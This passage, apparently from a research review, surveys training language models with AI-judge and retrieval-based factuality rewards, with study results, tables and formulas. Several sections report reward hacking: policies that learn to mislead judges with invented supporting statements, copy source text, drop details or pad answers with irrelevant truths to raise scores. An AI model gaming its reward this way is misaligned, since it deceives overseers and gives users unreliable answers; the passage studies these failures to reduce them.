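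It is still unclear whether how easily a judge is fooled depends more on its own ability or on its advantage over the policy. Wang measured a judge's ability as the chance that it scored a correct answer above a wrong one before training. Across the 12 pairings, better judges were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the judge's advantage over the policy was weaker, at −0.30, and could be zero. One planned comparison also suggests that the judge's own ability matters more. The 3B judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet training fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner. However, with only 12 pairings, the difference between the two correlations was too uncertain to settle the question.

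Wang's experiment provides little evidence about policies that are better than their judges, because only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this case with much larger models, training a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on verdicts from the weaker Flash Lite. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's 67% and peaked at 72.6%. It then fell while the reward kept rising, and the verdicts became less closely related to correctness. An even weaker judge failed sooner, but weakening the judge also increases the policy's advantage over it, so either could explain this result.

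The peak shows that an imperfect judge can still be useful for a while. In the same experiment, training with a reward for correct answers reached 77.3%. Adding a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided raised the peak from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept the verdicts reliable for much longer. The criticisms needed a length limit, because without one they grew longer and longer and led the judge to reject almost every answer.

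### When truth scores higher but falsehood persists

Even at the start of Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted correct answers far more often than wrong ones. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Epistemic Traps* that this may not be enough to make a language model truthful. In their formal model, a truthful answer is rewarded with probability $p_T$ and a fluent falsehood with probability $p_F$. A learner that estimates the two probabilities separately will choose the truthful answer whenever $p_T > p_F$.

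Xu and colleagues instead assume a learner that confuses fluency with accuracy. It treats the two probabilities as $\theta$ for falsehood and $1-\theta$ for truth, so evidence that one pays well counts as evidence that the other pays badly. If a share $m$ of its answers are fluent falsehoods, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its experience is

$$\theta^* = m\,p_F + (1-m)(1-p_T),$$

and it prefers falsehood when $\theta^*$ is above 0.5. Take $p_T = 0.8$ and $p_F = 0.7$. A learner that has always been truthful arrives at $\theta^* = 0.2$ and stays truthful. One that has always written falsehoods arrives at 0.7 and continues, even though truth would earn more. The dividing line is at $m = 0.6$. Truth is the only stable outcome if $p_T > 0.5 > p_F$, meaning that the judge must reward most truthful answers and reject most fluent false ones.

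By that standard, a judge that accepts 65% of wrong answers is not good enough. But the result depends on an assumption about how the learner works. DPO and most reinforcement learning compare the rewards of different answers directly, so a policy that can produce both kinds of answer may not have this problem. Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six model families without training any of them. The models chose repeatedly between correcting a user's factual mistake and agreeing with it, with their past rewards listed in the prompt. Their choices broadly followed the predicted pattern, but the experiment tested agreement with users, not hallucination. The result for hallucination uses the same mathematics with the two actions renamed.

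### From arithmetic to factual prose

A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a judge that takes the time to work through it can often find an error in a solution. But a judge can't work out a birth date it never learned. Requiring the judge to answer the question itself before grading would help only with facts it knows. If it knows the birth dates of 30% of the obscure people it is asked about, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.7. If the judge and the policy are the same model, the judge may well recall the same false date and accept it.

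The upper limit of $1-a$ still applies if we treat each atomic claim as a separate answer. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the preference-tuned Llama 2 had a factual precision of about 42% on biographies, so a judge that checked one claim at a time could overrate them by up to about 58 points. For GPT-4o's biographies, where more than 90% of claims had support, the limit would be below 10 points. How much a judge can overrate a model therefore depends on the subject as well as the model, and a good result on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 89%, is weak evidence that the limit is also low for claims about obscure people.

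However, most judges give one score to a whole answer, and a single false date may hardly affect that score. None of these experiments tracked how often a judge without sources accepts false claims in prose as training continues. The closest evidence is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, in which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on general instructions, including writing tasks. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9.

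Most policies trained with judges that gave a score without reasoning first eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, up to 14B, allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty or giving the judge a rubric for each instruction. Rubrics raised the 14B judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement, but the policy trained on its scores still declined.

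Judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to solve the problem, since policies trained on their scores also scored well when gpt-oss-120b was the judge. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of these policies, they found it had learned to mislead the evaluators instead of following the instructions. Its answers included statements invented to support them. GPT-4.1 also rated this 8B policy highly, giving it 89.6% on a public creative-writing test, ahead of several much stronger models.

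### Confident and cautious wording

Factual prose can express doubt, unlike a final number, but judges that reward confidence would discourage a policy from admitting uncertainty. Assertive writing distorts people's perception of factual errors, while the evidence about AI judges is mixed. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), assertiveness predicted which answer judges preferred 64.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. Judges also slightly favoured hedged answers, with hedging predicting their preference 54.3% of the time. Qualification, a related attribute, was almost as predictive as assertiveness, at 64.6%. These are correlations, and better answers may also tend to be more assertive.

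*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, a 2025 study of hiring evaluations, found that two Llama judges gave very low marks to sensible interview answers that began with cautious phrases such as "I try to". The judges' stated reasons were that the answers lacked detail or were too general, so the cautious wording may not have been the only cause of the low marks.

Training data labelled by GPT-4V shows the opposite preference. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined pairs of answers about images, with the two answers differing in length by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. It also found that judges can reward hedged wording when the answer's visual content stays the same.

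Whether a judge favors confident or hedged wording seems to depend on the judge and the task. Either bias could harm factual accuracy. A policy trained to sound certain will state guesses as facts, and one rewarded for every "appears to be" may add the phrase to well-supported claims, so that readers can no longer tell which claims are doubtful.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did, and all eight models showed this bias. It appeared with and without a scoring rubric, and revealing the names slightly reduced it.

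Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for its quality, but it doesn't show which judge was right. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may write that dose in an answer, then rank the answer highly because it matches what the model learned. Judges may also be biased towards related models' answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of this among judges built on Qwen, which tended to favour one another's answers about images.

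Much of what looks like a judge favouring its own answers may be uncertainty about which answer is better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges voted for their own answer when it was wrong or worse than the rival answer. They then replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from another model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it is not favouring itself. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On general instructions, however, Qwen2.5-32B still chose its own inferior answer 11.9 percentage points more often than a comparable one from another model.

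The distinction between self-preference and uncertainty matters most when developers build preference pairs from several models' answers, because a judge based on one of those models could favour its own style. In self-rewarding training, the policy writes both answers, so a preference for its own work can't decide between them. Uncertainty can still affect the choice, because when the judge can't answer the question, its vote depends largely on how the two answers look.

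## Rewards that check a text against a supplied source

When a model summarises an article or describes an image, a reward can compare its text directly with that source. This makes invented details much easier to catch than they are for a judge without sources. But a reward that only penalises unsupported statements gives no credit for useful ones, so a policy can also raise its score by leaving things out or copying from the source.

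### Entailment as a reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment model with 11 billion parameters as the reward for summarisation. It had learned from a public dataset of text pairs labelled for entailment, not from summaries. Given an article $x$ and a complete summary $y$, it outputs the probability $q(x,y)$ that the summary follows from the article. The logarithm of this probability is the reward, which the policy receives at the last token. With a KL penalty, training maximises

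$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\alpha)\log q(x,y) \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The result that DPO starts from also gives the ideal policy here:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; q(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

Roit and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, which give exponents of 4 and 9. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two summaries, one with an entailment probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The ideal policy writes the better-supported one about 10 times as often at $\alpha = 0.2$, and about 200 times as often at $\alpha = 0.1$. The formula favours informative summaries only to the extent that the starting model already tends to write them, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives that tendency less weight.

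The main test used XSum, a set of 200,000 BBC news articles. Each article's opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. The opening sentence often contains facts missing from the rest, and earlier research found that only 20% of these summaries follow from their source. Supervised training on XSum therefore teaches a model to add unsupported details.

Three people rated each of 100 summaries per model, answering yes or no to each question. The last column shows the share of summaries in the whole test set that the entailment model accepted.

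| Summaries | Supported by the article | Cover the important points | Concise | Accepted by the entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum's own | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | not reported |
| SFT | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 63.9% |
| SFT on entailed summaries only | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 83.2% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 94.7% |

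The reward doubled the share of summaries that people considered supported, a far larger increase than filtering the training data with the same entailment model produced. Raters found nearly all the summaries comprehensible before and after training, so there was no sign of the broken text that over-optimisation can produce. The two settings of $\alpha$ used different sampling temperatures, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference between them.

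The gap between 94.7% and 56.6% arose partly because raters were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, and partly because the entailment model missed errors. Most raters rejected 39 of the best policy's summaries, and 28 of those contained a small addition, such as a name, number or job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The entailment model accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the article. If so, it could accept a true detail that the source never mentions.

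They also trained a policy on the Reddit posts from OpenAI's 2020 project and compared it with that project's human-feedback policy. The entailment model classified 99.4% of the new policy's summaries as consistent with the source, compared with 94.6% of the human-feedback policy's and 94.1% of the SFT baseline's. On a separate measure based on question answering, the three scored 77.6, 74.2 and 74.3 respectively. The human-feedback policy's summaries were longer than the SFT baseline's but no more consistent. The new policy and the human-feedback policy came from different projects, so they differed in more than their rewards.

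### Shorter summaries with fewer details

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the average XSum summary shrank from 21.7 tokens to 17.7. The share of its words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, although long copied passages remained rare. Shortening often improved the summaries, since many of the omitted details had no support in the article and raters thought the shorter summaries covered the important points better.

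Still, some of the lost detail was probably useful. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's classification of a summary changed during training, nearly always from rejected to accepted. In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail. For example, an early version of one summary said that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter", and a later version said only that they had been arrested. In another 13 cases the policy had used a vaguer phrase, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than that they landed in Florida. By the end of training, the smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, was writing summaries about half as long as the reference summaries, but length barely changed for the policies with 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

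Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, saw the same drift when they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on XSum with smaller entailment models as the reward. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Numbers are easy to get wrong, and leaving them out is an easy way to avoid a penalty.

On Reddit posts, where the reward models had learned from human preferences, the summaries drifted in the opposite direction and doubled in length. The longest stretch of text they shared with the post also doubled in length.

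### Why averaging reward models doesn't solve this

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether combining several reward models would prevent these problems. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models. They could then compare groups of five reward models that shared their pre-training with groups that did not.

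Averaging reward models helped most on the tasks with human preferences. In one test, the SFT model wrote 64 summaries of each Reddit post, and the reward picked the best. With a single reward model, the chosen summary beat an ordinary SFT summary 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five models with shared pre-training raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pre-training raised it to 90.0%. With the entailment reward, averaging helped only slightly, and separate pre-training made little difference.

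As with a panel of judges, averaging can't remove errors that all the models share. Write each reward model's score as $r_i = r^* + b + e_i$, where $r^*$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is an independent error. The average of $k$ models then has error variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(b) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{k}.$$

If both variances are 1, averaging five models cuts the total from 2 to 1.2, but adding more models can't bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is optimal for their average score. If that average is biased, the policy is too.

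A further problem is that entailment rewards measure only consistency, so even a perfect entailment model would give a vague summary full marks. For example, it would correctly accept a summary that says only that two people were arrested, as long as the article supports this.

### Copying instead of writing

Copying is another way to satisfy a consistency check. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied it in models that answer questions from supplied passages. Their starting reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker considered supported. If a share $\rho$ of the sentences is copied, and the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of those the model wrote itself, the reward is

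$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

The checker accepts nearly every copied sentence, so $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$, and copying more raises the reward. For example, if $s_c = 0.98$ and $s_a = 0.90$, raising the copied share $\rho$ from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the reward from 0.932 to 0.956, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text.

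| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| No restraint | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Without a penalty, the model mostly copied and wrote very little. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. The penalty for copying made the model refuse most questions and write empty sentences such as "The song was released", which the question already implied.

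Pham and colleagues changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, it adds something to the question and the passages support it. They also credited each sentence separately, whereas ordinary training raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer together. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median changes were a 38% lower error rate in the sentences the model wrote in its own words and a 46% increase in the number of such sentences that were supported. Human annotators who checked one of the models found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training.

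The method detects copying by matching runs of words, so a close paraphrase still counts as the model's own writing. Because the method gives no credit for declining to answer, the trained models declined less often, including on questions the passages didn't answer.

### Scoring faithfulness, completeness and conciseness

A reward can also measure directly what a summary leaves out. An invented news item shows why this matters:

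> A bakery in Harwick is recalling its nut-free biscuits. Tests found almonds in packets sold since 2 May. Anyone with a nut allergy should not eat them. The bakery opened in 1987.

The key facts are the recall, the almonds and the warning. Summary A copies one sentence: "A bakery in Harwick is recalling its nut-free biscuits." Summary B reads: "A Harwick bakery is recalling its nut-free biscuits because some contain almonds. People with a nut allergy should not eat packets sold since April."

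| | Faithfulness (sentences the source supports) | Completeness (key facts covered) | Conciseness (sentences that carry a key fact) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 100% | 33% | 100% | 78% |
| Summary B | 50% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

An entailment model should accept A and reject B, because B gives the wrong month. Yet A could harm someone with an allergy, since it calls the biscuits nut-free and never mentions the almonds. The average of the three scores ranks B higher, but counting faithfulness twice would rank A higher, at 83% to 75%. Even with separate scores, developers still have to decide how much a missing warning matters compared with a wrong date.

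Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, used these three measures to label training data. They collected summaries by 13 models of 14,000 documents, including news, medical papers and meetings, and compared four kinds of AI feedback. The judge saw the document each time. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 92,000 pairs for each kind of feedback:

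| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| 8B judge, one overall score | 83.6% | 59.4% | 45.3% |
| 70B judge, one overall score | 87.8% | 59.5% | 51.4% |
| 70B judge, three scores from 1 to 5 | 88.9% | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| 70B judge, checking each sentence and key fact | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

When the judge was the same 8B model as the policy, training made the summaries less faithful. Human evaluators also found that faithfulness fell, from 90.2% to 86.8%. This is one of the clearer reports of AI feedback reducing factual consistency, and it happened even though the judge was given the source. A judge must also be able to compare the summary with the source reliably.

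Asking the 70B judge for three scores was no better on average than asking for one, but checking individual sentences and key facts produced a large gain. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the training pairs. Judges that gave broad scores rated almost every summary from a large language model highly, and 81% of the rejected summaries in the three-score data came from three older, smaller models. With the detailed checks, only 31% came from those models. More of the pairs therefore compared good and bad summaries by modern models, so the policy was no longer mostly learning to write unlike an old one.

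The automatic evaluation used the same method as the detailed feedback, which could have favoured the model trained on that feedback. But people who assessed summaries of 70 documents also ranked that model first, with scores of 98.0% for faithfulness, 69.7% for completeness and 95.9% for conciseness. It scored higher on all three than Llama 3 70B, which had not been trained on the feedback.

Training for one quality at a time lowered another. Training on pairs chosen only for conciseness cut completeness from 58.3% to 49.3%, and training on pairs chosen only for completeness lowered faithfulness to 84.6%. Pairs chosen only for faithfulness raised it to 94.2% and reduced completeness by less than one point. Training for faithfulness therefore need not cause the sharp loss of detail seen with entailment rewards, at least when DPO trains on a fixed set of summaries.

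The training method also affected copying. Supervised fine-tuning on the best summary of each document reduced the share of new phrasing from 69.6% to 58.8%, while DPO on the detailed feedback barely changed it (69.1%).

### Giving the reward model a true description

For image descriptions, the source is a picture, and a reward model that reads pictures poorly may miss the same errors as the policy. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by giving the reward model, but not the policy, extra text with each image, usually five captions written by people. If the policy describes a dog that none of the captions mentions, the captions are evidence that the description may be wrong. The 10,000 preference labels came from people, whom the researchers asked to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, so the method used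 human feedback, not AI feedback.

They tested a policy with 7 billion parameters on LLaVA-Bench, which measures general answer quality, and on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-4 did the scoring on both, and higher is better:

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary human feedback | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Human feedback with captions | 94.1 | 2.1 |

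Ordinary human feedback improved general quality but not the hallucination score, and Sun and colleagues attribute that lack of improvement to longer answers. The version with captions improved both, but it also added penalties for length and for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so the captions may not account for the whole gain. The researchers also point out that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench.

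A later test was less favourable. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people check answers from the 13-billion-parameter version of this model and found hallucinations in 72.6% of them, compared with 67.1% for LLaVA 1.5 7B, which had no feedback training.

### Checking a description claim by claim

Yu and colleagues' own method uses AI feedback and doesn't need captions. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt about an image. A language model splits each answer into atomic claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open model then answers each question from the image. An answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely than "yes", and the higher-scoring answer is preferred in a DPO pair.

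This score would normally favour short answers, so Yu and colleagues removed pairs until the preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average. They trained two policies for four rounds, with new answers and labels each time. The table shows the share of answers with a hallucination:

| Policy | Judge | Invented objects, automatic test | Any hallucination, human check |
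|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 54.5% to 10.5% | 67.1% to 44.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | The same model | 19.4% to 4.5% | 52.7% to 35.6% |

The automatic test covers only common objects in detailed descriptions. The human check is broader but used only 146 questions. It shows a smaller improvement, and more than a third of the answers still contain hallucinations.

OmniLMM's result shows that a model can reduce its own hallucinations by judging its own output when it has access to the evidence. For example, if it misdescribed a clock in an image, it can check the description by answering a narrower question about the clock from the same image.

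Most of the improvement came from splitting the answers into claims. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the judge's preferences when it checked each claim, but with 66.7% when Yu and colleagues asked it for an overall score. After training on the open model's claim-by-claim feedback, 20.6% of answers contained an invented object, compared with 53.1% after training on its overall scores and 37.9% after training on an existing dataset labelled by GPT-4V.

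Yu and colleagues also tried preferred answers written by people instead of by the policy itself, and the rate of invented objects was 25.7% rather than 10.1%. They suspect that the model learned superficial differences in style, a problem that may also have affected *FLAME*'s experiment with retrieval-assisted biographies.

### Counting what a description leaves out

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts both false claims and missing ones, whereas the RLAIF-V score counts only the false ones. Its judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compares the policy's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. The judge uses the reference only as a guide to what to look for, so it does not penalize a correct detail that the reference lacks.

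For comparison, the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on a single overall score from the same judge. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more facts. The average score on a public captioning test fell from 69.5 to 67.9 when the judge was given a reference caption and to 65.8 when it wasn't. Training on the counted differences instead raised the score to 71.5.

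Developers can choose the balance by changing how heavily severe errors count. The researchers measured the results on 160 images:

| Weight of the most severe errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Same as minor errors | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1.6 times | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 2 times | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Each step removed false claims and added missing facts. The same judge supplied both the training signal and these counts, but three experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them.

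*Ground What You See* (2026) rewards useful detail more directly, by testing whether a language model can answer a question about an image from the caption alone. A caption that makes only one safe statement would fail most of these tests, but the reward only encourages details needed to answer the question.

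## Rewards that check claims against retrieved evidence

Most questions people ask a language model come without an article or picture to check the answer against, so rewarding factual accuracy requires retrieving evidence. Several groups have done this by using measures designed to evaluate long answers, such as VeriScore, during training. Lin and colleagues used a similar check for their factuality pairs, but they scored a fixed set of answers once. The methods described here score new answers throughout training, so the time and computation needed for each check matter much more, and the policy has many more chances to exploit the check's mistakes.

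### From an answer to a reward

Suppose a model writes that the lighthouse in Harwick is a stone tower, was built in 1871 and is 31 metres high. A language model splits this answer into three atomic claims. A search engine retrieves passages for each claim, and a separate call to a language model labels the claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A formula combines the labels into a single reward, which the training algorithm uses to update the model that wrote the answer.

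The first step, extracting claims, is unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. Two annotators also agreed that 24 of 300 extracted items were not claims.

The search source also affects the score, because VeriScore counts claims with inconclusive evidence as unsupported. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed.

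The labels can also be wrong. On claims where the two annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Most of its mistakes therefore penalise true statements, so training on its labels favours facts that are easy to find online.

Wrongly accepted claims are rarer at first, but training can make them more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with medical and science questions, using a panel of reference models as the standard. GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched the panel's 76–82% of the time. When GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger verifier, whose verdicts matched the panel's 92% of the time, only narrowed the gap.

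Combining the labels involves choices that evidence can't settle, such as whether an inconclusive claim should count against the answer and whether a true but irrelevant claim should earn credit.

For the last step, both methods below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

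$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The advantage applies to every token, so any false claims in a well-scored answer become more likely too.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers mostly at Meta, uses a reward with three terms. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $S$ have support,

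$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J.$$

$J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how strongly detail and relevance affect the reward. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The 1 in the denominator of the precision term means that a single correct claim earns only 0.5, while ten correct claims earn 0.91. If one more claim has probability $p$ of being supported, adding it changes the expected value of this term from $S/(T+1)$ to $(S+p)/(T+2)$, which is an increase only when

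$$p > \frac{S}{T+1}.$$

An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 should include another claim only if that claim is more than 73% likely to be supported. A helpfulness score can reward claims that are much less certain.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first on 3,000 synthetic questions with its own most precise answers, and then with GRPO on 4,000 more. They tested several weightings. The table gives averages over six sets of open-ended questions, with GPT-4o judging the win rates:

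| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
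| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because many of its true statements had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term to the precision term raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. The researchers chose this version, without the detail term, as their main model.

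The trained model's hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, was 31.9%, compared with 55.0% before training. In one example, the starting model's description of Bellevue Hospital in New York included a made-up founder and a made-up number of emergency visits per year. The trained model left both out and added the hospital's address. In biographies, 53% of the trained model's claims still lacked support.

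DPO on pairs chosen by VeriScore reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but its win rate was 37.8%. Because DPO had no relevance term, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from scoring new answers during training.

The researchers tested helpfulness, but not whether the model kept other general skills, such as mathematics or coding. They used VeriScore in both training and evaluation, though with different underlying models, and no humans checked the results. A much shorter reproduction by Amatya and colleagues did not find the same gains.

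### Rewarding only answers without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a simpler rule, the binary retrieval-augmented reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved passages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The method does not extract individual claims, and a statement that the passages neither support nor contradict does not lower the reward. To save time, the researchers collected up to ten web pages for each prompt before training and searched only those pages during training.

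They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and compared it with four alternatives. In the table, the rate for long answers is the share of claims without support, and the rate for short answers is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures answers to general instructions and is one of the ten general tests.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
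|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on factuality pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Judge's overall quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on a judge's overall score made long answers less accurate, which is direct evidence that ordinary AI feedback can increase hallucination. This training also raised Qwen3-4B's hallucination rate from 66.2% to 68.1%. When Chen and colleagues corrected a factual error in one answer, the judge's score barely rose.

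The VeriScore reward in this experiment appears to have had no relevance term. The drop in AlpacaEval is therefore consistent with the Meta researchers' precision-only result and doesn't show how their full reward would have performed.

With the binary reward, the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). Scores on the general tests also stayed stable on average. The largest consistent loss was on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the 8B model lost 2.0 points and the 4B model 1.4. Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, so the stable scores partly reflect this stopping rule.

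The binary reward gives no credit for detail, and longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims earns the reward 21% of the time and one with 14 claims 49% of the time. The method relies on the KL penalty to keep answers from becoming too short. In one test with a penalty weight of 0.001, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. With a weight of 0.001, the main 8B model kept its AlpacaEval score, so the right weight seems to vary.

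A binary reward can also leave GRPO without a training signal, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt. If each had a 5% chance of passing, all eight would fail in 66% of groups.

They also tried three other rewards: a 0–10 factuality rating, a VeriScore threshold, and the share of claims without a contradiction. With each, the policy could raise its reward by changing its style or stating irrelevant truths. Their preferred reward is harder to raise through style, but the policy can still get the full reward by stating irrelevant truths.

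### Three answers under each reward

Suppose a model writes three answers to the question about the Harwick lighthouse:

- **Short and correct:** two claims, both true.
- **Long with one error:** twelve claims about the lighthouse, eleven of them true and one giving the wrong height.
- **Long and mostly irrelevant:** one true claim about the lighthouse and eleven true claims about lighthouses in general.

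We assume that the search finds evidence for every true claim and against the wrong height, and that the second answer is the only one the judge prefers to the starting model's.

| Answer | Precision term only | Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | All three ($\lambda = \mu = 0.1$) | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Long with one error | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0 |
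| Long and mostly irrelevant | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1 |

The relevance term puts the useful answer only slightly ahead of the irrelevant one. A second error would lower the useful answer's score for precision and relevance to 0.87, below the irrelevant answer's score.

The binary reward gives the useful answer 0 because one number is wrong, and gives the short answer and the irrelevant one 1 each. The KL penalty then favours whichever of those two the starting model was more likely to write. If no retrieved page gave the lighthouse's height, the answer with the wrong figure would also score 1.

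*Only Say What You Know* compares the binary reward with a VeriScore reward on four models. It reports VeriScore's F1, averaged over five test sets:

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
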